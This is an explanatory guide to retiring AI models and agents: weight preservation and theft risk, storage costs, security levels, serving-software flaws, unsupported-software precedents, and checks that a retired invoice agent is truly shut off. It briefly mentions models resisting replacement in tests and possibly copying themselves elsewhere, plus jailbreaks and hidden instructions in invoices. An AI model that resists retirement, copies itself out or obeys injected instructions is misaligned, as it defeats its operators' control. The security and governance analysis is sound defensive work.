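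Anthropic also thinks models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and calls this its most speculative reason. The retirement interviews are weak evidence on that question because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a model's answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the company.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* collects many of the reactions to Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights. The software developer Simon Willison dismissed the arguments about models' own interests as "bizarre science fiction", but fully supported archiving the weights. Others wanted Anthropic to do more. Janus, a pseudonymous writer who studies Claude models, said Anthropic should keep running old models or pay a trusted organisation to do it. Some users suggested that outsiders interview the models, because Claude might be more guarded with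 Anthropic's staff. Mowshowitz supports adding outside interviews, but doubts that a model's answers to outsiders are any more genuine.

Mowshowitz also points out that the promise holds only while Anthropic exists. The company could fix this by naming an organisation to take over the archive.

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, thinks Anthropic has promised too much. He argues that if a model already in use turned out to have an extremely dangerous ability that testing had missed, such as designing biological weapons, keeping its weights could be reckless, because someone might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic's commitments contain no exception for such a case. Haggstrom also objects to the argument from the replacement tests. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they shouldn't have deployed it.

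Willison's position shows that the case for storage doesn't depend on model welfare. Research, investigations and the chance to correct a hasty retirement are reason enough to keep an ordinary model. Haggstrom's objection is more serious, and its strength depends on what a thief could do with the weights.

### What storage and serving cost

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing one copy costs $40 a month, or $480 a year. Three copies cost $1,440 a year, not counting security and staff.

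Serving the model costs far more than storing it because the weights have to be in the memory of specialised chips. If each chip has 192 gigabytes, the weights alone need 11 chips. Chips often come in servers of eight, so the provider would need two servers, or 16 chips in total. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, keeping one instance ready all year costs about $420,000, nearly 900 times as much as storing one copy.

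| Arrangement | Approximate cost a year |
|---|---|
| One stored copy | $480 |
| Three stored copies | $1,440 |
| Research access, 10 hours a week | $25,000 |
| One instance always ready | $420,000 |

These figures leave out engineers' time. Mowshowitz notes that someone has to keep each old model compatible with the provider's changing systems, however few people use it. The chips also have other uses. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, it said that removing little-used models would help it serve the newer ones better.

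Research access by appointment is therefore a reasonable compromise. A provider could load the old model for a few hours each week and let approved researchers book time. This schedule would be too slow for an invoice agent or a chatbot, but it would work for most experiments.

### Whether it matters if someone steals an old model

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without the provider's monitoring or limits, such as filters and account bans, because these protect only the provider's own service. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), the thief would also need enough computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal. An old model also lacks any training that taught its successors to refuse newer kinds of harmful request.

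Anthropic tells Claude in its constitution that anyone who has stolen its weights has no legitimate authority over it. This might hinder a careless thief, but a competent one could retrain the model to ignore it.

The provider should judge how much harm the theft would do by comparing the old model with what the thief could download legally. Openly released models "never really" retire, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* puts it, because anyone with a copy can keep running them. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, while closed models usually stay in service for more than a year. The median time from release to retirement was 16 months in Siddiqui's count of 22 retirements, which Ku and Siddiqui rechecked.

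For example, Opus 4.5 will be nearly 14 months old when it retires. If open models were eight months behind, a thief could have downloaded a model about as capable six months before that. Stealing the weights would still embarrass Anthropic and might reveal trade secrets, but it would probably give criminals few new abilities.

This argument fails for models retired soon after release. Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash after 56 days, so its weights may still have been better than those of any open model its size. An older model can also be worse than open models overall but better at one dangerous skill. Before deciding that an old model is harmless, the provider should test it against current open models on the most worrying tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

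Someone who steals the weights could also look for prompts that get around the old model's training and try them on its successors, which may have the same weaknesses. Weights can contain personal data too, as Szep and colleagues found with fine-tuned models. Sealed storage limits this risk unless the weights leak, because nobody can query the model to extract the data.

There doesn't seem to be a public case of someone stealing a retired model. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, but both were current models.

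### Models restricted for dangerous skills

Claude Mythos Preview needs separate treatment. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic deprecated it on 9 June but hasn't set a retirement date.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. On that estimate, other leading models would catch up around November 2026, and open models some months later. A copy stolen today might therefore still give a criminal abilities they couldn't get by downloading an open model. That advantage will probably be gone by the end of 2027, but Anthropic should test this before relaxing its security.

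Deleting the Mythos Preview weights would remove less risk than it seems to, because Anthropic also runs newer models of the same class. A thief would presumably prefer one of those unless the old model was easier to steal, so Anthropic should protect the old weights at least as well as the new ones.

Deleting the weights makes more sense in Haggstrom's example, where the provider withdraws a model because it has a dangerous ability that no other model has. Even then, researchers would want to find out why the tests missed that ability. A reader replying to Haggstrom suggested keeping such a model in a secure offline facility for a limited period, then deleting it. That is sensible if the provider sets the deletion date in advance and someone independent has to approve any extension. Anthropic would have to change its promise to preserve model weights, and it would do better to announce the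 exception now than to break the promise in an emergency.

Deletion also works only if it removes every copy, using the methods described for training data. If someone has already stolen the weights, deleting the provider's copy doesn't affect the thief's copy and leaves defenders without one to study.

### Why not release the weights

Some critics wanted Anthropic to publish its old models. The #keep4o community similarly demanded that OpenAI release weights that handle only text. Public release would let researchers repeat experiments and let users keep a familiar model without depending on the company that made it.

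Altman said in early 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, a remark Willison recorded. That August, OpenAI published two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, but these were new models, not retired ones.

A provider can't recall a model after releasing its weights, whatever anyone later discovers about its abilities. A research licence wouldn't stop a criminal who had the files. Mowshowitz adds that release could expose trade secrets. Janus, who wanted Anthropic to keep serving its old models, accepted that it was reasonable for the company to protect those secrets.

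The case for release gets stronger as open models overtake the old one, because releasing its weights then adds less danger. A provider could set a review date a few years after retirement and publish the weights if current open models outperform the old model on every dangerous skill the provider has tested. Waiting does little harm if researchers can use the model in the meantime.

### RAND's security levels

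In 2024, RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, based on interviews with 32 experts. Each level adds to the measures of the level below and is meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers; a record of every copy |
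| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Central storage; several people approve sensitive access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely separate network; supervised access for everyone |

RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time, partly because customers need constant online access to a model. A retired model in storage has no customers, so the provider can disconnect it completely. This removes one of the main obstacles to SL5, though the provider would still have to meet its requirements for staff, suppliers and buildings.

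RAND intended its security levels to fit companies' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which match security to a model's abilities. Retirement doesn't reduce those abilities, so a retired model should keep the same protection until tests show that it needs less.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the levels to the techniques used to build models. RAND says the measures at the lower levels closely match good industry practice, which most leading developers "might already be implementing". This is an informed guess that isn't based on inspecting the companies. Anthropic's promise to preserve its weights doesn't include details of how it will protect them.

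### Protecting weights in storage

**The provider should keep as few copies as it safely can.** Three copies in two places would survive a failed disk or a fire. Every extra copy gives a thief another target, so staff should delete those left on training systems and researchers' machines. Any copies on partners' platforms also need guarding, for example if Amazon or Google still serves a Claude model after Anthropic has retired it.

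**The archive should be offline.** At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy 2 terabytes over a network in about four and a half hours. A hardware limit of one megabit per second would increase that to 185 days, giving staff much longer to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits were practical for models in use, but an archive doesn't need an outgoing connection. But 2 terabytes fits on a portable drive, so the provider also has to control who enters the room and what they carry out.

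**No single person should be able to unlock the weights.** The provider can encrypt them and divide the key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. One way is to choose a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then give each person a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and reveal the key. Two points fit a different parabola for every possible key, so two dishonest employees who combine their points learn nothing about it. The provider can also lose two of the five points and still decrypt the weights.

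This method could help with the gap Mowshowitz identified. Anthropic could leave an encrypted copy with an outside organisation and give three of the shares to independent trustees, who could restore the model if the company closed. But the trustees could also open the copy while the company was still in business, so Anthropic would need to choose them carefully.

**Somebody should review every entry in the archive's access log.** This is feasible because people should open an archive only a few times a year, though it would be impossible for a model that answers millions of requests. Any unplanned access warrants immediate investigation.

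**The provider should test whether it can restore the model.** An archive may contain intact weights but lack the program that runs them or the tokenizer, which divides text into the units the model processes. New chips may also be unable to run the old program. The provider should store the software, settings and instructions with the weights, then try restoring the model on a separate, secure system every year or two and whenever it replaces its hardware.

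The test should compare the files' hashes with saved ones, to show whether the weights have changed, and the model's behaviour with answers recorded before retirement. Those answers won't match word for word. In the tests that Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed, the wording of a model's reasons changed between identical runs in 24% to 40% of cases, but its decisions rarely did. A restored model should therefore pass if it makes the same decisions about as consistently as the original did. For Opus 4.5, the easiest time to record those answers is before 22 January, while the model is still in service.

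## Running a model after its support has ended

Some operators want to keep using a model after its retirement date. A company that sells medical software, for example, may have to repeat expensive safety tests whenever it changes the model. It can ask the provider for private access to the old model, or switch to an open model that it can run on its own machines for as long as it likes.

### Dedicated capacity from the provider

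OpenAI offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown only "in some cases" and tells interested developers to contact its sales team. It doesn't publish a price, a time limit or any security terms.

Dedicated capacity probably costs too much for small companies. At the earlier estimate of $420,000 a year for a model with a trillion weights, the invoice company would pay about $40 for each of its roughly 10,400 invoices. A smaller model would cost less, but an employee could probably still do the work more cheaply. Dedicated capacity makes more sense for a business that sends millions of requests.

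The provider still runs the servers under this arrangement, so it presumably keeps their software up to date. The operator should have the provider confirm this in writing, along with the end date, a named contact for problems, and whether its filters and abuse monitoring will continue. An operator with a fine-tuned model should also ask whether the agreement covers it, since hosts such as Microsoft set separate end dates for fine-tuned models.

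### What ages in an open model

Suppose the invoice company replaces its classifier in January 2027 with a small open model on its own server, and the developer stops maintaining that model in 2028. The new classifier will keep sorting invoices as before. The company needs its own copy of the weights, partly because a stranger could later take over the model's name.

The weights don't change, but other things do:

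| Part | What happens over time | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests | People find security flaws in it | Install new versions |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse | People find new jailbreaks, and nobody trains the model to resist them | Filter inputs and limit what the model can do |
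| Knowledge | Laws, prices and tax rates change | Put current facts in the prompt |
| Help from the developer | Nobody responds to reports of problems | Investigate them itself |

Stale knowledge is easy to overlook because it doesn't produce an error message. A model trained in 2025 may apply that year's tax rate to a 2029 return and explain the calculation clearly. The company should supply the current rate and have ordinary code do the arithmetic.

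How much the end of support matters depends on what the model is used for. A classifier that sorts similar invoices into fixed categories may work well for years, but a chatbot that gives the public legal advice could become unsafe within months.

### A flaw that attackers tried within 13 hours

LMDeploy is an open-source program for serving models, including ones that read images. When a user sends it the web address of an image, the server downloads the image. Versions up to 0.12.0 didn't check whether the address led to a private system, so an attacker could make the server send requests to addresses inside the company's network. This is called server-side request forgery.

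GitHub published a description of the flaw on 21 April 2026. The security company Sysdig saw the first attack on one of its honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract attackers, 12 hours and 31 minutes later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker made ten requests in eight minutes, using the model server to look for databases, an administrative page and the AWS service that gives a machine its cloud credentials. The attacker also switched between two models, probably to look less suspicious.

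No working attack had been published at the time. Sysdig pointed out that the flaw's description named the affected file and setting and included sample code, which was enough for someone to ask a language model to write an attack. The incident is evidence of how quickly attackers try new flaws, but because the target was a decoy, it is not evidence of how many companies they have harmed this way.

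Monthly updates are too slow to keep up with attackers who need half a day to exploit a flaw, and a company that has stopped installing updates will remain vulnerable to every flaw found afterward.

### Old weights on new software

Operators can keep an old model and still update the software that serves it. vLLM, another popular serving program, had a flaw from version 0.8.3 until it was fixed in 0.14.1. An invalid image made vLLM return an error message that revealed a location in the server's memory, according to *CVE-2026-22778* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. This reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. Combined with a second flaw in an image decoder, it could let the attacker run programs on the server.

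The vLLM fix didn't involve the weights, so an operator could install it and keep the same model. Operators who get vLLM through another company's product may have to wait longer for the fix. The database received the entry on 2 February 2026, and Red Hat, which includes vLLM in several products, was still adding security notices to that entry on 29 June.

The serving software can also reach the end of its life before the model does. Hugging Face's *Text Generation Inference* says that the company's serving program is now in maintenance mode and will accept only minor fixes and light upkeep. It recommends vLLM, SGLang and other programs instead. An operator should move the old weights to one of these while both programs still work, and compare the two programs' answers on the same test cases.

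Installing security updates for the serving software may become difficult if new versions stop supporting the old model's design. The operator then has to choose between the model and the updates. If the server handles anything from outside the company, the operator should choose the updates and replace the model.

### WannaCry and the Windows XP story

People often cite WannaCry as proof that unsupported software is dangerous. In May 2017, this malicious program locked more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. Many accounts blame the damage to Britain's National Health Service on Windows XP, an operating system that Microsoft no longer supported.

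The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that trusts cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations didn't report any harm to patients.

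But most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Microsoft had released a patch in March, and the NHS's technology agency had asked trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it. The attack came on 12 May. The health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had complied.

Most infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, but that doesn't mean Windows XP was safe. XP ran on only about 5% of NHS equipment and Windows 7 on more than 90%, so most infected machines would have run Windows 7 even if XP machines were several times as likely to be infected. The National Audit Office doesn't give an infection rate for each system.

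Some XP machines were also hard to replace. Certain MRI scanners had XP built in, and only the manufacturers could update them. The trusts could have protected these scanners by disconnecting them from the network, though staff might then have had to move scan results by hand. Properly managed firewalls would also have protected trusts, even those that had not installed the patch.

This shows a company with an old model that support doesn't help if nobody installs the updates, and that it can run an unsupported product more safely by cutting off the routes an attack would take.

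### CISA's deadlines for unsupported devices

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, took a stricter approach in February 2026, when it ordered civilian federal agencies to remove unsupported edge devices. Edge devices, such as firewalls, routers and the gateways staff use to connect from home, sit between an organisation's network and the internet. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines a device as unsupported when its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or supplies security updates.

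Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets out the deadlines, and GuidePoint Security's *CISA BOD 26-02 Signals a New Era of Edge Device Lifecycle Accountability* explains how the two removal dates differ.

| Deadline | What agencies have to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Install supported software where it exists, unless this would disrupt a critical function |
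| May 2026 | List every device that appears on CISA's list of unsupported products |
| February 2027 | Remove the listed devices that have passed their end of support |
| August 2027 | Remove all other unsupported edge devices |
| February 2028 | Have a permanent process for finding devices before their support ends |

CISA issued the order mainly because attackers can reach these devices from the internet and use them to get into newer, supported systems behind them, and because it knew of "widespread exploitation campaigns" by advanced attackers. The order also covers equipment and services that contractors run for agencies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. CISA doesn't fine agencies that miss a deadline, but it and the White House budget office track their progress.

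The directive covers network equipment, not AI models. Its reasoning applies best to a model server that strangers can reach from the internet and has access to other systems, and much less to a classifier on an isolated machine.

CISA asked for an inventory nine months before the first removals, a sequence that is useful for any operator. For a device that an agency can't replace immediately, CISA recommends installing the last supported version of its software. The operator of an old model can do the same with the serving software, but this only gains time, because the last version won't contain fixes for flaws found later.

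### Paying for more time

Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025 and sells security updates to customers who need more time. Microsoft's *Cost and coverage* gives the price for organisations as $61 per device in the first year, doubling each year for up to three years, so all three years cost $427 per device. The updates fix only security flaws that Microsoft rates critical or important, and the price doesn't include technical support.

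An organisation that joins the Windows 10 Extended Security Updates (ESU) programme in its second year also has to pay for the first, so it can't save money by waiting to see whether an attack happens. The rising price gives customers a reason to leave before the schedule forces them to. For organisations, the last updates arrive in October 2028, according to TechRepublic's *Windows 10 ESU Cheat Sheet*.

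Microsoft was less strict with consumers. It had planned to end their Windows 10 updates in October 2026, but in June it added a year by editing a support page, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* now gives the end date as 12 October 2027, so people who had bought a new computer to meet the first deadline could have waited.

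No major AI provider seems to publish a comparable offer for retired models. A good one would have a fixed end date, a price that rises each year, security fixes for the servers, and updated filters against new jailbreaks. OpenAI's dedicated capacity might include some of this, but customers have to negotiate the terms privately.

### Where a model differs from old software

A programmer who fixes a code flaw changes particular lines and publishes a new version. Anyone can then tell from a server's version number whether it has the fix. With vLLM, for example, the operator only has to check that the number is 0.14.1 or higher.

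Developers can't fix a jailbreak by editing a line of code, because a model's tendency to refuse is spread across its weights. They can train the model further on examples of the attack, but someone may get past the new training by rewording the prompt. The extra training can also change how the model handles ordinary requests, so the operator has to test it again as if it were a new model, even if they kept the old one to avoid that work.

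Developers also cannot recall weights they have released. Microsoft cannot recall old copies of Windows either, but most people who run Windows want it to be secure and will accept a patch. Immediately after WannaCry, Microsoft released a patch for Windows XP, although support had ended years earlier. But someone who uses an open model to write malicious software benefits from the model's weaknesses and has no reason to replace it.

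The word "unsupported" also fits open models badly. Under CISA's definition, many of them would arguably count as unsupported from the day of release, because nobody promised to monitor them for defects or supply fixes. An operator who waits for an end-of-support announcement may never see one.

An old model is easier to isolate than an old version of Windows. An operating system has to run many programs and connect to many other machines, so isolating it usually makes it much less useful. A model only has to receive and return text. The invoice company can run its classifier on a machine that does nothing else, and the classifier will work just as well.

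### Conditions for staying

An operator who keeps running an unsupported model should meet all six conditions. The middle column shows how they apply to the invoice company's open classifier.

| Condition | What the company does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Gives one employee the job of checking for serving software updates every week | The owner has left, or can't say which version is running |
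| An end date | Sets a date for replacing the model, such as January 2029 | The date has passed or moved without anyone's approval |
| Isolation | Lets only the invoice program connect to the server, and blocks the server's outgoing connections | A request from an outside computer gets an answer |
| Reduced permissions | Accepts only a category name from the model and keeps credentials off the server | The server can open the mailbox or the accounting system |
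| An outside filter | Checks each invoice before the model reads it, and holds it if the check fails | Invoices still go through when the filter is off |
| A tested way out | Runs the saved test invoices through a current model every six months | Nobody has run the test since the migration |

Many operators don't isolate their systems even at a basic level. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI services exposed to the internet. Only 2% required a login at the web server, though some of the others may have had protection that the scan didn't detect. On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for using open models on one's own computer. About 55% had model names that Rapid7 interpreted as signs of unauthorised use, according to Ransomfeed's *I server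 Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*.

An attack can arrive in a document the model processes, so blocking incoming connections isn't enough. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0599* (2026) describes a flaw in version 3.3.6 of Hugging Face's serving program. When the program served a model that reads images, it searched each input for image links and downloaded whatever they led to, even if it later rejected the request as too long. A supplier could use up the server's memory by putting a link to a very large file in the text of an invoice. Blocking outgoing connections would stop the download. Using a text-only model would also avoid this flaw and the ones in LMDeploy and vLLM, since all three involved images.

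If a jailbreak succeeds, the damage depends mostly on what the model is permitted to do. When a model sorts invoices and the program using it accepts only a category name from a fixed list, an invoice with hidden instructions can at worst end up in the wrong category. An unsupported model that can make payments is much more dangerous, so a person should approve every payment it prepares.

The filter also needs software updates. Companies often place filters in a gateway, a program that passes requests between their applications and the models. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports two serious flaws in one such gateway, LiteLLM. A gateway may hold the keys for every model the company uses, so a break-in there could do more damage than one on the old model's server. The owner should check both the filter and the gateway for updates.

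Unlike Microsoft's customers, a company that runs its own open model doesn't get a larger bill each year, so it can easily ignore the model's end date. Any extension should last no more than a year and require written approval from someone other than the model's owner. The company should also retire the model early if the serving software stops getting security fixes or if the classifier's score on recent invoices falls below the agreed pass mark.

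Testing the plan for replacing a model includes practising the switch as well as comparing scores. When WannaCry struck in 2017, the health department had a plan for responding to a cyber attack but hadn't tested it with local organisations, and it wasn't immediately clear who was in charge. Once a year, the invoice company could turn the old classifier off for a day and sort the invoices with the replacement or by hand. If the payments still go out on time, the company can shut the old server down on the day someone finds a flaw that has no fix.

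## Checking that the retirement is complete

On 22 January 2027, someone at the invoice company may close a ticket titled "Retire old agent". The closed ticket is evidence that this person considered the work finished, but they may have deleted a file containing the payment key and left the key active, as many owners of leaked keys did in Demir's study.

Better evidence comes from the system that controls each item, such as the service that accepts a key or the platform that starts a scheduled agent. The company can't check Anthropic's copy of the weights, so it can rely only on Anthropic's public statements about them.

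Most of these checks pass when a request fails, but a request can also fail for an unrelated reason, such as a mistyped address. Staff should therefore send each test request before the retirement, confirm that it succeeds, and save it. If the same request fails afterwards, the retirement is the likely cause.

### Call the old model name

Staff should call Claude Opus 4.5 by both its names, using a key that still works for other models. Both calls should return a 404 error. If staff use the old agent's disabled key, Anthropic will reject the key, and they won't find out whether the names still work.

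Whoever checks the retirement should send a request with the old model name directly to Anthropic, then repeat it through the company's own gateway, if it has one. A gateway might pass the request to a fallback model, so the old name would keep working inside the company after Anthropic has retired the model.

Redirection makes this check harder because requests for the old name still succeed. A team that looks only at its error rate could conclude that nothing still depends on the old name, so it has to search its request records for that name.

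### Try every revoked credential

The company has kept a copy of each old credential for this test. The test should be a harmless request, such as reading the account's name, from a machine that the service normally accepts, because some services reject requests from unfamiliar addresses even when the credential is valid.

Only some refusals count:

| Response | Usual meaning | Has the company shown that the credential is dead? |
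|---|---|---|
| 401 | The service rejects the credential | Yes, at this service |
| 403 | The service recognises the credential but forbids this action | No, other actions may work |
| 404 | Nothing exists at this address | No, the address may be wrong |
| 429 | Too many requests | No, try again later |
| No answer | A network fault or a blocked connection | No |
| 200 | The request succeeded | No, the credential still works |

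A credential that one service rejects may still work on another. For example, the accounting system's sign-in page might reject the old service account while its reporting interface still accepts the account's key. The test system from December may also hold a copy of the account. Staff should list everything each credential could open and test the credential on every item.

They should also repeat the mailbox test the next day. Some services verify a token's signature and expiry date but don't check with the issuer whether it has been revoked, so an access token issued that morning might work until it expires. Staff should test the refresh token separately by trying to get a new access token with it.

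### Search the logs for successful activity

Next, staff search for any successful use of the old agent's identities since 22 January. The logs of the mailbox, the accounting system and the payment service matter more than Anthropic's, because a thief can use those accounts without calling a model. Refused attempts are worth reading too, since they usually come from a program that someone forgot to update.

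An empty log search is reassuring only if the log still works, and people often remove an agent's logging along with its code. Staff can use the credential tests to check the log. If they tried the old payment key at 10:15 and the log shows no refusal at that time, they can't rely on the log. Some logs record refusals but not successes, or the reverse, so staff should also look for a payment that the new agent is known to have made.

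Because the old agent read mail with an employee's permission, a search by user name also returns the employee's own activity, so staff have to filter by the application's identifier. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, proposes linking each agent's actions to its own identity, which would make this search much easier.

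### Confirm that nothing can start the agent

Staff should get the list of schedules and webhooks from each platform rather than from the ticket, including paused schedules, which anyone with permission can resume. They should also check every machine the agent ran on, because Knight Capital's losses began with one unchecked server out of eight.

To check the whole chain, the company can email itself a test invoice for a small amount and wait for both the mailbox trigger and the next weekly run. This should produce exactly one proposed payment, from the new agent's service account. If the old agent is still running, the accounting system's duplicate rule may block a second payment, so staff should look for a blocked entry as well.

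The check should also cover programs that use the agent's output. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* gives the example of a retired fraud detector whose customers receive false alarms because somebody left an API on.

### Restore a backup in isolation

Backups from before 22 January contain a working copy of the old agent. Staff should restore the most recent of these on a machine with no network connection and see what starts. The isolation is essential because a restored scheduler may immediately start running the jobs it missed.

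Restoring a backup of the agent's server brings back copies of old keys, but the services will still reject them. Restoring a backup of the accounting system is more dangerous if the company runs that system itself, because the backup includes the list of valid accounts. It would recreate the deleted service account, with its roles and possibly a working key.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, advises operators to make sure they can restore "a known good state". In an annex to its implementation guide, ETSI (2025) also says that nobody should be able to reinstate an AI system after the end of its life. These requirements are in some tension, but the company can satisfy both by adding revoked accounts and deleted schedules to the list of deletions that staff repeat after any restore, before they reconnect the machine.

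The recovery plan may also name a retired model. ETSI's guide suggests that a chatbot could switch to a second provider or a local fallback model when its main model is unavailable. Whoever checks the retirement should read the part of the plan that covers fallbacks and call each model named there.

### Watch one full cycle of the rarest job

The last check is to wait, because a forgotten copy of the tax job might not run until 5 April. The company can set an alert for any use, successful or refused, of the old model name, keys or accounts, so nobody has to read logs every day until then.

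On 5 April, staff should check that the new agent produced the tax figures and that nothing tried to use the disabled Claude key. Monitoring until 12 April covers another weekly payment run and leaves time for late retries.

The list of schedules should determine how long monitoring lasts. AWS warns against relying on people's memory of which agents exist, and a job that runs once a year is especially easy to forget. If the invoice company had a yearly job, it would have to keep monitoring until that job's next scheduled date.

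### The invoice agent's completion record

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* recommends writing a final report with the reason for the retirement, the date and the staff responsible, and recording who authorised each deletion. The invoice company's record also includes the evidence for each item and anything still unfinished.

This invented example shows the record on 12 April 2027. A real one should name people, because job titles change hands.

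The company retired Claude Opus 4.5 because Anthropic had retired the model and the company had moved to Claude Opus 5.5. The IT lead did the work, and the finance manager authorised the deletions and checked the record.

| Item | Ended | Owner | Evidence | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, both names | 22 January | IT lead | Error 404 with a working key | Anthropic keeps the weights |
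| Fine-tuned classifier and training file | 12 January | IT lead | Classifier returned an error while GPT-4.1 mini still answered; file no longer listed | None |
| Payment service key | 22 January | Finance manager | Error 401; no successful use since | None |
| Accounting service account | 22 January | Finance manager | Error 401 at sign-in and reporting interface | Still in backups until 30 June; delete again after any restore |
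| Mailbox grant | 22 January | IT lead | Access and refresh tokens refused on 23 January | None |
| OpenAI key | 22 January | IT lead | Error 401 | None |
| Claude key | Disabled 22 January, deleted 12 April | IT lead | Error 401; no attempted use on 5 April | One refused call on 1 February, from a monthly report script; IT lead moved it to Opus 5.5 |
| December trial accounts | 22 January | IT lead | Error 401 on every test system | None |
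| Schedules and webhooks | 22 January | IT lead | None listed; test invoice produced one proposed payment | None |
| Old sessions and memory | 9 April | Finance manager | No longer listed; auditors' copies saved | None |
| `invoice-agent-rules` bucket | Still open | IT lead | Empty; owned by the company's AWS account | Keep the name; review each January |
| Tax job | Moved by 4 January | Finance manager | New agent ran it on 5 April; figures checked by hand | None |

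The classifier's error must have come from the deletion, not from the base model's shutdown, because GPT-4.1 mini was still responding on 12 January.

The watch should catch problems like the script that failed on 1 February. It ran once a month, so the company would have missed it if it had closed the record in January. After a refused call like this, someone has to find the program and update it. A successful call with an old credential is much more serious, and the company should treat it as a break-in until somebody can explain it.

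Exceptions don't have to delay closure if each has an owner and either a review date or an event that ends it. An identifier or the last four characters of a key is enough for the record, which shouldn't contain the credentials themselves.

Someone other than the person who did the work should check the record. In a small company, that could be the finance manager or an outside accountant, who can ask to see a few of the tests repeated.

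### What the standards cover

ETSI's standard, published in December 2025, has 13 principles, and only the last, Principle 13, concerns the end of a system's life. When an organisation transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data, it must "securely dispose of these assets". During decommissioning, it must "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". In both cases, it must involve the data custodians, the people or organisations that control permissions for the data.

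In the implementation guide's examples, a company that retires a chatbot deletes its conversation logs, prompts and configurations, and data custodians verify that the fine-tuning data has been deleted. A provider that closes a public language model service notifies its customers, then deletes their uploaded data once the notice period ends. None of the decommissioning examples includes revoking a key or stopping a scheduled job.

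NIST puts more emphasis on keeping retired models. Its AI Risk Management Framework asks organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely. *Govern*, part of the playbook that accompanies the framework, recommends planning for dependent systems, the move to a replacement and possible future investigations. It also recommends deciding where to store retired models and for how long. NIST's *Manage* covers deactivation, including backup systems and clear responsibility for the decision.

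*Govern* lists "usernames and passwords" among the things an organisation may need to preserve so that it can understand or run a retired system, but includes no advice to revoke them. A company that followed this literally could store working credentials beside the archived agent. The company should instead keep a list of the accounts, revoke the credentials and issue new ones if an investigator has to run the system.

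Official work on agents' identities addresses the problem more directly, but much of it is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and suggest a standard called SCIM as one way to remove an agent's identity from several systems at once. Their draft sets no requirements. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since begun a series of posts on the subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

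| Thing | ETSI standard and guide | NIST playbook | NIST draft on agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Deletion, in one of the guide's examples | Storage for a set period | Nothing |
| Fine-tuned models | Deletion of data, checked by its custodian | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| Model names | Nothing on retired names | Nothing | Nothing |
| Credentials | Limits on permissions during use; no revocation step at retirement | Preservation of usernames and passwords | Questions about revocation; SCIM as an option |
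| Agents | Logging during use; no steps for stopping them | General procedures for deactivating AI systems | Separate identities and logs; no shutdown steps |
| Integrations | An inventory of assets and their connections | Planning for dependent systems | Nothing on retiring them |

The guidance therefore gives the least practical help with agents that are still running and with customers' credentials, although these can do the most damage after a retirement. An operator could delete all its data as ETSI requires, archive the model as NIST suggests, and still have an agent with access to its bank payments.

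Other recent guidance fills part of the gap. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. These include recommendations for revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), but they are intended for US federal agencies and cloud providers. In May, CISA (2026) and five other security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on adopting AI agents. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* lists layered defences, governance and authentication among the guidance's main themes.

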